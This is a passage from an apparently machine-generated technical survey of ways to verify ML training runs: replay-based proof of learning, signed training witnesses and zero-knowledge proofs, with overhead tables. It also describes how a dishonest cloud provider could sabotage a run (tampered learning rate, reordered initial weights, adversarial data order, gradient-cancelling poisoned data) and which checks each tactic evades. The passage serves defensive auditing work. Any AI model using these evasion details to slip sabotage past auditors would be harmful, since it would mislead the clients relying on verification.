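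The method worked for every pairing of three types of graphics processor, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run. The rounding log also takes up about 96 megabytes per step, which would total around 7.5 terabytes for the 100-epoch ResNet-50 run, although the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step. The method doesn't yet cover training spread across many machines.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduced the overhead enough to test its system on language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters. At every step, the system adds a signed record to a chain, with hashes of the data and the optimizer's state and a compressed fingerprint of the weights. It replays about 1% of the steps during training, so an outside verifier mainly has to check the records. It would detect tampering with about 99% probability if 500 steps were altered, but with only 1% probability if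 one step was.

The fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program, which is an engineering assumption and not a mathematical guarantee. The protocol also doesn't check the initial weights, so the verifier must draw or check them independently.

### Proofs that need no rerun

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights or data. The verifier doesn't repeat the training, but producing the proof usually takes far longer than the calculation.

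*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 78,000 steps would take over two years. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network of about the same size, so proving 78,000 steps would take under 22 hours.

Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model does on test examples, which an auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. This avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. By adding up measurements of the main components, they estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof can confirm that a model performs badly, but it can't show whether someone interfered with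 its training. A client who has the weights could run the same test without a proof.

| Method | Trainer records | Check | Overhead | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Weights at intervals, batches, settings | Repeat the largest updates, with a tolerance | Storage for checkpoints | ResNet-50, about 23 million |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Hashes of weights, rounding log | Repeat the whole run exactly | Trainer 1.2–1.4 times, auditor 1.3–1.7 times the usual time | GPT-2, 117 million |
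| Liu and Sharma | Signed record of every step | Replay about 1% of steps | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2.02 billion |
| Kaizen | Commitment to the weights, proofs | Verify the proofs | 882 seconds per step | 10.1 million |
| *zkDL* | Proof for each step | Verify the proofs | Under a second per step | 10 million |

### Faithful runs of a bad recipe

These methods show at most that the trainer followed the declared recipe, not that the recipe is good. Suppose a client pays a cloud provider to train the digit network, and the provider wants the run to fail or take longer.

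If the provider secretly uses a learning rate of 0.000001 instead of the agreed 0.001, repeating any step exactly at the agreed rate exposes the change, because the weights should have moved about a thousand times as far. A committed seed makes little difference to this check. But if the provider wrote the settings file used for the check and put 0.000001 in it, every step matches and the run passes.

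With a committed seed and a standard initialization routine, the verifier can regenerate the initial weights and detect any reordering before training starts. Without a seed, the verifier can only test the distribution of the weights, which looks normal even after reordering. The verifier also needs a clean copy of the software, because a doctored library would produce the same reordered weights on both machines. The recipe has to name the device, because PyTorch uses different random number generators on CPUs and GPUs, and correctly generated weights could otherwise fail the check.

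An adversarial data order also passes verification if the verifier repeats the order the provider reports. If the provider commits to a shuffle seed in advance, the verifier can detect the adversarial order at the first batch that differs from the expected shuffle. The provider can't avoid this by searching for a seed that produces the order it wants, because the chance that a random shuffle of 60,000 images starts with a particular sequence of 100 is about 1 in 10^478.

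| Tampering | No committed seed | Seed committed in advance | Written into the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different learning rate | Caught if an exact check covers an affected step | The same | Passes |
| Reordered initial weights | Passes a distribution test | Caught by redrawing them with clean software | Passes |
| Adversarial data order | Passes if reported truthfully | Caught by regenerating the shuffle | Passes |

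Someone therefore has to read the training recipe. A learning rate of 0.000001 is easy to spot, but a custom initialization routine that sorts its weights could be hard to find in thousands of lines of code. A fixed data order could be mistaken for a curriculum, a common technique that shows a network easy examples first. Hashes also can't show that data is harmless, since poisoned examples that cancel the total gradient would pass every check if they were already in the dataset when the trainer hashed it.

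### Official guidance and providers' promises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers such attacks in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The taxonomy lists control of the source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries, as a possible attacker capability. For large datasets collected from the web, it recommends that publishers release cryptographic hashes and that users check their downloads against them.

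NIST also notes that availability attacks usually show up in ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but that it is better to stop them during training. The main countermeasures it describes for that stage are cleaning the data and using training methods that tolerate some poisoned data, neither of which would help against an initialization routine that had been tampered with.

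Training providers promise much less than a verifier would need. In 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers set a seed, and its documentation said that the same seed and settings should give the same result, except in rare cases. Customers could not rerun a job elsewhere to check it, because they never received the weights. PyTorch's documentation warns that results may differ between versions and types of hardware even with identical seeds, so a provider can plausibly attribute a small mismatch to the hardware.
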